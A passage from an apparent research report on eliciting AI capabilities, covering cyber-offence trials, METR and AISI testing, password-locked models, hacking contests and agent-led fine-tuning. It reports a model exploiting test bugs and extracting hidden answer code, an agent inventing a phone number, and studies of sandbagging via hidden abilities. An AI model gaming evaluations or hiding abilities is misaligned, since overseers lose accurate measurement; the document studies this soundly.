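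The strongest evidence against the need for skill comes from two studies by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to leading models from 2025 and asked everyone to attempt three chains of linked hacking challenges. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's measured effects were not statistically significant.

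RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each one in under an hour. The people in the trial had been allowed eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to get past frozen processes.

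The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from the tool, because both changed at once. Claude Code can run commands and read the results, while the people in the trial had to copy text between a chatbot and the target system. Half of those with AI access also had requests refused. In one case, an agent benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the same system. The operators were also researchers who knew the challenges from the first study, so they were better placed than a real novice to notice that something had gone wrong.

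Even with these problems, the result is good evidence that a holder doesn't need its own security experts for tasks of this kind. Much of the skill the first group lacked is now built into the model and Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers did that elicitation once, and anyone who installs Claude Code benefits from it.

The most recent tests suggest that this now extends to much harder targets. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do, so in this case access mattered more than skill or money.

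### Where skill still counts

Someone has to decide how to divide a computing budget, and a poor choice can waste most of it. The 50 million tokens that produced a 30% success rate in AISI's illustration would also be enough for 25 short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵). Real attempts are less independent, as in the 8-GPU-hour experiment, and a model whose 5% rate comes from always solving the same one task in 20 gains nothing from the other 24 attempts.

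Whether several short attempts beat one long one depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones on the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten runs did better once the budget reached 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they needed at least 23 million, because each attempt had to be long enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget.

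In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) offer a rule for deciding whether skill or computing budget is the scarce input. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where a computer can score every intermediate solution. They then rated each agent at each budget using Elo, the chess system that turns wins and losses into ratings.

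Their benchmark for comparison is simple repetition. Suppose one holder makes n independent attempts at a problem and another makes m, with the same model. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first holder has it are n to m. On the Elo scale, that is a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n / m)

so ten times as many attempts always gives a lead of 400 points. At first, several of the agents improved faster than this within a single run, because they learned from what they had tried. Later they all fell below it, at which point the holder would do better to start afresh. On one packing problem, three runs of about 33 million tokens beat one run of 100 million by 264 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. They beat ten short runs by 355 points.

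A holder can copy this rule for free, but finding the best length for its own task requires test runs and an automatic score. AISI recommends a related check, dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes at several budgets and choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success.

Skilled people also notice failures that more tokens won't fix. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke 42 of the 49 first-tier cryptographic schemes when given two hours and 47 when given 16. The extra time let it build and run attacks but didn't make it better at devising them, and some of the remaining attacks were sound but needed more computation than 16 hours allowed. *CryptanalysisBench* suggests that a little human help at the end could raise the results well above what the model achieved alone. RAND's researchers gave this kind of help by dealing with the frozen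 processes, which took no knowledge of hacking. Working out why GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 would take much more expertise, because AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking ability or the ability to keep to a long plan.

Human experts can also still learn more from a long effort than agents do. Liu, Mang and colleagues compared agents with past contestants in a multi-day programming competition. The agents improved little after the first day, while the ten best humans kept improving and overtook them. A well-resourced holder that employs such people has a capacity for sustained improvement that a larger token budget did not provide in this test.

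When a program can check the work, the evidence from 2026 suggests that computing budget is scarcer than skill, though a single task often needs only a small budget. Skill is scarcer when a person has to judge the result.

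## Whether a holder can find out what its model can do

Before paying for experts or more tokens, a holder would benefit from knowing how much better its model could do. Published scores aren't enough to determine this, because they come from other people's tasks and setups. The holder can run its own tests, but those measure only how well the model does with the methods the testers tried, and a method nobody tried may work better.

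### A test score is a lower bound

Let C(B) be the ceiling, meaning the highest success rate that any feasible method would get from the model on a given kind of task with a budget of B. Suppose a holder tries k methods within that budget, such as different prompts, scaffolds or rounds of fine-tuning, and their success rates are s₁ to sₖ. The measured score S and the elicitation gap G are then

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

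G = C(B) − S

None of the success rates can be higher than C(B), so G is never negative. Trying another method can raise S or leave it unchanged, so more testing can improve the lower bound on C(B) but never produces an upper bound. The holder knows S but not C(B), so it can't calculate G.

If new methods stop raising S, that is only weak evidence that S is near the ceiling. The models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench, for example, stopped improving with longer runs but still scored much higher when the researchers counted only the best of ten attempts.

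All this assumes that the holder measures each success rate accurately. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the holder tests each on 50 questions. The best score will average about 63% by luck alone, and the holder will wrongly think that prompt is better than the others. Retesting it on new questions fixes this, but a holder with only 50 questions and answers has none left.

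Cheating can distort a score much more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited bugs in the test or broke the rules of the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended mostly on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
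|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The first is probably the safest lower bound, since the model might have solved some of the tasks if it hadn't cheated. A holder that never reads its model's transcripts would get something like the third figure without knowing it.

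### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt at a task. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures and no successes:

highest plausible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
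| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that succeeds at a task about a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row in roughly one test out of 20, so ten failures are not conclusive. Sixty failures in a row lower the upper bound on the model's success rate to about 5%, and halving that bound takes twice as many attempts.

Even a success rate of one in 1,000 can matter, because reinforcement learning can turn it into a high one, as in the earlier example. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 3,000 runs without a success, which would cost about $30,000 at the roughly $10 AISI paid for an average long run.

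It also matters how the holder spreads its attempts. If it makes six attempts at each of ten tasks and all of them fail, it has 60 failures but has seen only ten tasks. Models often solve a task nearly every time or hardly ever, so the share of similar tasks that the model can solve might still be close to 26%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's testing in 2026 also uses six runs per task. METR can accept the uncertainty about each task because it fits a single curve to the results of more than a hundred tasks.

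These bounds apply only to the setup that produced the failures. By the formula, Sun and colleagues' small Qwen model probably had a success rate below 2.3% on each puzzle it failed 128 times, but it solved them all after reinforcement learning. No one could have predicted this by running the untrained model more times.

### Planting an ability and looking for it

To measure the gap between what a model can do and what elicitation brings out, researchers need a model whose best possible performance they already know. They can train a model to hide an ability, then check which methods recover it.

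In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained open models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to answer well only when given the right one. Anyone who tested the model without the password would see only the weaker performance.

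The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. They used four tasks: writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked with very few examples. On tasks that need a long written answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a whole written answer contains more information than one letter and is harder to memorise. Explaining mistakes in code was a partial exception, since performance improved quickly but never reached the level achieved with the password.

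Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered a model's ability in other subjects, even when the researchers had hidden the ability in each subject behind a separate password. On MMLU, whether this worked depended on the subject. So a holder may not need examples of everything it hopes the model can do.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers written by Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, no matter how many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A small holder that writes its own mediocre examples could face the same limit.

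The researchers also tried training the model without demonstrations, using only a check of whether each answer was right. In the simplest method, the model answered 640 problems, and they fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 answers in all. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes in code.

Reinforcement learning worked less well in maths, where the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the problems. It rarely produced a right answer for the training to reward. Reinforcement learning couldn't recover anything from a model locked to produce only random text. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped, because the model then produced enough right answers to learn from.

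The choice of method also depends on how deeply the ability is hidden. *The Elicitation Game*, from 2025, added a harder lock called circuit-breaking, which changes both the model's internal representations and its output when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of locked model, but steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from models with the harder lock. Combining methods also seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it.

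Before trying more expensive methods, a holder can write the first words of the model's reply. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which studies models that might underperform on purpose, found that this recovered part of a planted ability without any demonstrations or training. The step-by-step prompt of 2022 worked in much the same way, so the method is reasonable to try on any model.

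These results suggest that failed prompting is little evidence that a model lacks an ability, at least for tasks with long answers. A holder that has tried 50 prompts on a programming task without success might still get a good result from a single fine-tuning run. If the model still fails after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Natural abilities may be harder to find

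A planted ability is probably easier to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to elicit. One demonstration may not be enough in an ordinary model, which has had no such training. The researchers expect their results to be less informative about ordinary elicitation failures, where nobody has hidden an ability on purpose.

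The weak behaviour also made reinforcement learning easier. The researchers had trained the weaker model to imitate good answers, so its attempts at least resembled solutions, and some were right by luck. A real model may never try the approach that would work, and then reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

Some of the locks may have been easy to remove. On two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's own answers raised accuracy slightly, though the researchers judged this effect too small to explain their main results. They had also added the locks after the main training, when changes tend to be shallow. To check whether this mattered, they trained very small models from scratch with the lock already in place, on an artificial task of applying simple functions to a row of digits. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, which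 was still a small number.

The experiments also leave out much of what earlier sections count as elicitation, such as tools, better scaffolds and large amounts of further training. They test only whether a method can recover performance that some prompt would already produce, so a method that recovers all the performance locked behind the password could still leave the model well below C(B).

### What the weights allow a small holder to do

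Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a party if some prompt would elicit it but the party doesn't know that prompt. A capability can therefore be hidden from a hobbyist but not from a laboratory that has the same model.

The hobbyist can fine-tune the model, which outside testers of closed models often can't do. For its September 2026 assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR could send requests to the model for ten business days. Someone with an open model can take as long as they like and apply every method in the planted-ability experiments. Those experiments used models small enough for a skilled individual to train, but the largest open models are far too large for one person to train.

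Owning a model file doesn't guarantee that the model will run properly. When METR tests an open model, it first has to find a hosting service that runs the model stably and correctly. If a small holder's copy is badly configured, its test results may reflect setup errors rather than what the model can do.

Fine-tuning also requires good demonstrations or a way to check answers, so the holder must know what ability it is looking for. A small translation firm that wonders whether its model can handle patents can write ten good translations and fine-tune on them. It would not discover that the model can also find errors in the patents' chemistry, because it would have no reason to test for that and nobody to check the results. Public test results can suggest abilities to look for, but they mostly cover tasks that interest researchers.

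Even the best demonstrations a person can write may also understate a model's ability, because a model that can do a task better than the holder's staff could get worse by imitating them. The holder then needs a reliable way to check the model's work and reinforcement learning, which is harder to get working than imitation. Greenblatt and colleagues, who are specialists, had difficulty getting PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to work. They think eliciting complex behaviours may require the expertise of a large laboratory.

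Small holders also lack the information that developers give to trusted testers. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests. A year earlier, its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also drew on OpenAI's statements about the model's expected capabilities and how to elicit them.

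Outside testers of open models usually work without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. A holder that downloads an open model is in the same position, but with fewer staff. It can change the weights freely, but it may know much less than a tester of a closed model about what the developer has already tried.

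### Whose performance a test can bound

A test by skilled people can support an upper bound on what users will get out of a model, though no test can find the ceiling for every possible method. If the testers have more skill, money and time than any of the users, the users are unlikely to get much better results. Judging this claim means comparing the testers with the users, which is easier than imagining every possible prompt.

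This works best for a closed model. The developer knows roughly who has access and which tools they can use. It can repeat the tests when someone publishes a better method, and restrict access if the results are worrying.

If a model's weights are open, testers would have to match what anyone who downloads them could ever get the model to do, including large laboratories and people using methods that don't exist yet. No testing team is more capable than the whole research community. But testers can read the same publications as everyone else, so if they keep repeating their tests, they may be able to set an upper limit on what individuals with few resources can do with the model.

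OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss before its release was a test of this kind. Few users could match OpenAI's team at the time, so the results are a fairly good guide to what most people could get from the model in biology and cybersecurity in 2025, but a weaker guide to what a rival laboratory could get from the same weights in 2027.

A small holder can use the same reasoning, but its tests can set an upper limit only on what people with less skill and money than it has could get from the model. They are weak evidence of what a rich competitor or a well-equipped attacker could do with it.

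That is enough for some decisions. If a firm wants to know whether the model can draft its monthly reports, the same people will test it and use it, so their best result is a good estimate of what the firm will get. The fact that an expert could do better becomes relevant if the firm is deciding whether to hire one, or whether to worry that a competitor already has.

### Specialists who could not set an upper bound

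METR has tried for years to establish what leading models can't do, and its experience suggests this is difficult even for specialists. In September 2024 it tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no better than the best public model it had already tested, but METR could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended, so the low scores might have been due to the scaffold rather than the models.

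METR now tries to deal with such failures before the main test. Its staff first work on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review any runs that may have involved cheating. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the equipment and the tasks break.

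By 2026 the main difficulty had become finding tasks that the model fails, which are needed to set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR was running out of such tasks, and it warns on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

In June 2026, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set the bound. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set one through testing alone.

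METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices on an open-ended research task, and the results fitted the existing trend in capabilities. This kind of evidence can be reasonable, but it rests on the assumption that the trend hasn't suddenly changed.

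By November, METR had again described its conclusion about the limits of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as uncertain, and had relied partly on information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR cares most about were getting harder to measure.

A small holder has neither METR's staff nor its private tasks. But it will usually have a weaker model, so it is less likely to run out of tasks that the model fails. Its problem is closer to the one METR had in 2024, which was working out whether a better scaffold would have helped when a model failed.

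### A few expensive attempts

Most benchmarks give a model hundreds of tasks and report its average score. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should also give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and study closely what it does.

Some researchers argue that testers need large samples only to measure average performance. To find out what an agent can do at its best, testers do better to spend much more on each attempt and let people help with obstacles irrelevant to the ability being tested. An agent that can write good software may score zero on a benchmark because it can't get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. Removing such obstacles by hand is impractical across hundreds of tasks but easy for one.

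In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The researchers also found in its logs that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

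Other tests of this kind have cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship between cost and difficulty. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Repeating a test that expensive hundreds of times would cost millions of dollars.

Kapoor and colleagues describe these tests as a way to find the upper bound of what agents can achieve, meaning their best-case performance. In the notation above, a best-case success is still a lower bound on C(B). This bound is likely to be higher than one from a benchmark, because the testers have removed many causes of failure unrelated to ability. But if the agent fails, a larger budget or a different scaffold might still have worked.

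One success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that publishes an app on its only attempt might do so nine times out of ten or one time in ten. Kapoor and colleagues recommend also reporting pass@k or the success rate per dollar spent when testers can afford repeated runs. They accept that such small tests can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone, and an agent with internet access may have found a ready-made solution.

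The approach is practical for a small holder because it doesn't need a large test set or an automatic checker. An accountancy firm, for example, can give its model one real set of accounts, let it work for a day and have one of the firm's own accountants judge the result. If the attempt succeeds, the firm learns something about the model that it couldn't have learned from a public benchmark.

If the attempt fails, the accountant can tell that the accounts are wrong but probably not why. The model may have lacked the ability, run out of tokens or misread a file because of a fault in the scaffold. To find out why, someone has to read the log, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens for a long task, and recognise which failures could be fixed.

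## Whether shared testing and AI agents can replace in-house experts

A holder without in-house experts may be able to get some expertise elsewhere. Prize competitions attract outside specialists, government institutes publish test results for the largest open models, and AI agents can now do some of the fine-tuning.

### Two hacking competitions

In March 2025 Palisade Research offered $7,500 in prizes to see whether outside teams could get more out of AI than a single in-house team does. Petrov and Volkov, who ran the experiment, call this crowdsourced elicitation. In the first event, AI vs. Humans, teams had 48 hours to solve 20 capture-the-flag challenges from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests. Human teams could also enter. 403 teams registered, and 158 solved at least one challenge.

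Palisade had tried to choose challenges of which AI would solve about half, judging by how its own scaffold did on older ones. Most of the AI entries did far better than that:

| Entry | Who built it, and how | Solved, of 20 | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A start-up, with a custom scaffold that took about 500 hours to develop | 19 | 20th |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade, with an off-the-shelf tool and a prompt | 19 | 21st |
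| FCT | A team from a leading AI laboratory | 19 | 30th |
| Imperturbable | An individual, with existing tools and 17 hours of work | 19 | 33rd |
| Cyagent | Academic researchers | 18 | 34th |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 | 65th |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade, with its scaffold from the InterCode work | 14 | 66th |

One person built Imperturbable in 17 hours, and it solved as many challenges as an agent that took 500 hours to build. The developer spent much of the 17 hours on prompts, which anyone could copy. These prompts told the model not to guess the flag, to inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and to use tools that were easier for it to use. React&Plan, which specialists spent weeks developing in 2024, solved five fewer challenges than a commercial tool that anyone could install.

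But the event was too easy to show what the other 483 hours had added. Four entries solved all but one of the challenges, so they differed only in speed. Palisade had also made it easy to take part by choosing cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer.

The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, began a week later and was much harder. It had 62 challenges and attracted 8,129 human teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5, and its other two entries solved 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with external machines, which Palisade's scaffold couldn't do. Palisade blames this limitation for its results, but its agents could still attempt about 21 challenges, so it explains only part of the fall from 19 out of 20.

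CAI could probably have solved more challenges. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, write that they stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. They work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, so they had an interest in explaining the low final rank. Even so, CAI solved four times as many challenges as the off-the-shelf tool. Some of that difference may come from the underlying models, which Petrov and Volkov don't name for every entry. The rest suggests that a lot of engineering helps when the environment is more complicated than a folder of files.

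### What a small prize can buy

CAI won $750 for finishing first among the AI teams in the easier event, or $1.50 for each hour of development, which is too little to motivate anyone to build a scaffold. The prize gave Palisade access to work that a company had done for its own reasons, so $7,500 greatly understates what the elicitation cost.

Palisade also failed to attract most of the specialists it wanted. It invited nine start-ups that use AI for hacking, expecting them to welcome the publicity. None accepted, and most didn't reply. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such firms either serve particular customers and so don't need to prove themselves in public, or already have other evidence of their skill. Palisade also invited three research groups and two leading laboratories, and one of each took part. Alias Robotics and the individual entrants approached Palisade themselves.

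Competitions with more money attract more teams. Later in 2025, the Neurogrid contest offered a top prize of $50,000 and drew 155 AI teams, compared with six in Palisade's first event. CAI won by capturing 41 of 45 flags. DARPA, the US military's research agency, allocated $29.5 million in prizes to its AI Cyber Challenge, a scale that a government or a large company can afford but a small holder can't.

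But a small holder can use what the contestants publish. CAI's framework is open source, so anyone can use the 500 hours of work that went into it. The framework alone may not be enough to reproduce CAI's later results, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute those largely to alias1, the company's own specialised model.

It's also unclear how much of this would help someone with an open model. Palisade didn't restrict the entries to open models, and at least two of the four best used Claude Code, which its maker designed for closed ones. The results show that good scaffolds and prompts spread easily between people, but not how well they would work with a different model.

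A crowd also needs a task that the organiser can publish and a program can mark. A hospital that wants its model to summarise patient records cannot publish that task or have a program mark the summaries.

### Public tests of GLM-5.2

Government institutes test some open models soon after release and publish the results, so holders can at least find out what a competent team got from the same weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and both the UK and US institutes had tested it by the end of July.

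AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks, so the comparison doesn't depend on the lower token limit.

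The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar conclusion about hacking using different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also places the model level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, and level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

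| Test | Type of task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive | Hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
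| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Such results are useful partly because people can use them to check the developer's claims. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Neither AISI nor CAISI tried to find GLM-5.2's best possible performance. AISI did no special elicitation. CAISI used a standard ReAct agent, in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result in a loop, and it fixed the token budgets in advance. The results are lower bounds that allow a fair comparison between models without special elicitation, but they don't show how much better a specialist could get GLM-5.2 to perform.

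CAISI's notes show that even small choices affected the scores. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai supplies, which asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, the model's scores fell by 5–10%. All the models in the comparison scored at least 95% on these tests, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt could have concluded that GLM-5.2 was clearly worse at mathematics than its rivals. CAISI also says that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

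A holder can copy much of this setup for free, because CAISI lists the agent, the budgets and the source of its settings. CAISI also ran the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai appears to serve to its users. It first checked that its copy worked properly by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. A small holder could run the same check on its own copy.

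### Tests in the academic literature

AISI and CAISI cover only a few kinds of task. Someone who wants to know whether a model can read an insurance claim or mark an essay is more likely to find an academic paper on the subject. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how well such papers represent current AI. It found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education.

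They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale on which GPT-5 scores 150, to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was widening by about four points a year.

The figure is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available said when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for the others, and if their estimates were too late, the larger figure is too high. Researchers careful enough to record the date may also tend to choose newer models. In either case, the typical paper tested a model weaker than the best one available,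 but the size of the gap depends a lot on which papers one counts.

Missing information about settings may be a bigger problem for someone trying to learn from these papers. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was on or off. When a model fails in one of the other papers, readers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or the researchers had turned reasoning off.

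Several small omissions can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance. If the effects are independent, the combination preserves

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

or 39% of it. They stress that independence is a simplification, since a good choice of one setting can make up for a bad choice of another. They also didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many published failures a current model would avoid.

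About half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A holder of GLM-5.2 who reads that AI can't do a task should first check which model failed. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a free online tool that takes a paper's identifier and shows how far behind the tested models were. Their 13-item checklist for reporting settings would make future papers more useful to people who want to copy a successful setup.

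### Agents that do the fine-tuning

A holder can learn what worked for other people from competitions and published tests, but an AI agent could work on the holder's own task. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can do this by asking them to fine-tune small open models.

Each run has the same steps:

1. The agent receives a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, a test on which to improve it, and ten hours on one H100 chip.
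2. It gets no starter code or training data, but it can search the internet, choose any training method and measure its progress.
3. It submits a trained model, which the researchers score on the test.
4. Another AI model looks for cheating, such as training on the test questions. A run that cheated gets the untrained model's score.

Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing a correct command for another program). The overall score gives more weight to tests where the developers' own post-training added fewer points.

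One run shows the work a holder would delegate to an agent. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, at writing short programs. The agent found suitable data online and started training on about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, fixed a missing file and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's share of problems solved rose from 0% to 37.3%. Using the agent cost $4.62, and ten hours on the chip cost at most $30.

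The overall results in early 2026 were weaker. The untrained models scored 7.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised this to 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to 23.2% about half a year later. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%.

Much of the early gain came from teaching models to answer in the right format. A holder could have got most of the benefit in a few minutes by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which raised the base models' score to 18.1% without training. Opus 4.6 scored five points higher, entirely because of function calling, where it scored 75.9% and the prompted models scored 1.7%. On four of the other six tests, including programming and both kinds of mathematics, the prompted models did better, sometimes only slightly.

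In three cases an agent beat the developer's version:

| Model | Test | Agent's version | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Graduate-level science | 33% | 31% |

The comparison favours the agents because they trained each model for a single test, while the developers wanted models that could do many things. But many small holders need a model for only one task. A firm that wants a cheap model to turn customers' requests into database commands loses little if the model gets worse at writing poetry.

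### Better scores in late 2026

By November 2026, agents had become much better at this. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2% in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9% in Claude Code. The paper's own system scored 39.0% with the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

TrainExplorer tries to correct two problems with ordinary agents. They tend to keep adjusting the first training method they come up with, and they often change several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped. A planning agent therefore starts by picking suitable methods and data from a library of more than 300 research papers. Three other agents then work in a loop. One proposes a change to a single part of the training process, the second carries it out, and the third compares the result with the earlier version and records the findings.

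GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, so the new system added 7.3 points without changing the agent's model. The new system switched training strategies in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In a test on the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8%. Its score fell to 32.5% without the planning stage and to 34.2% when it could change several parts at once, so both habits the researchers set out to correct seem to matter. The scaffold could supply much of what an experienced engineer would contribute here, such as knowing the literature and changing one thing at a time.

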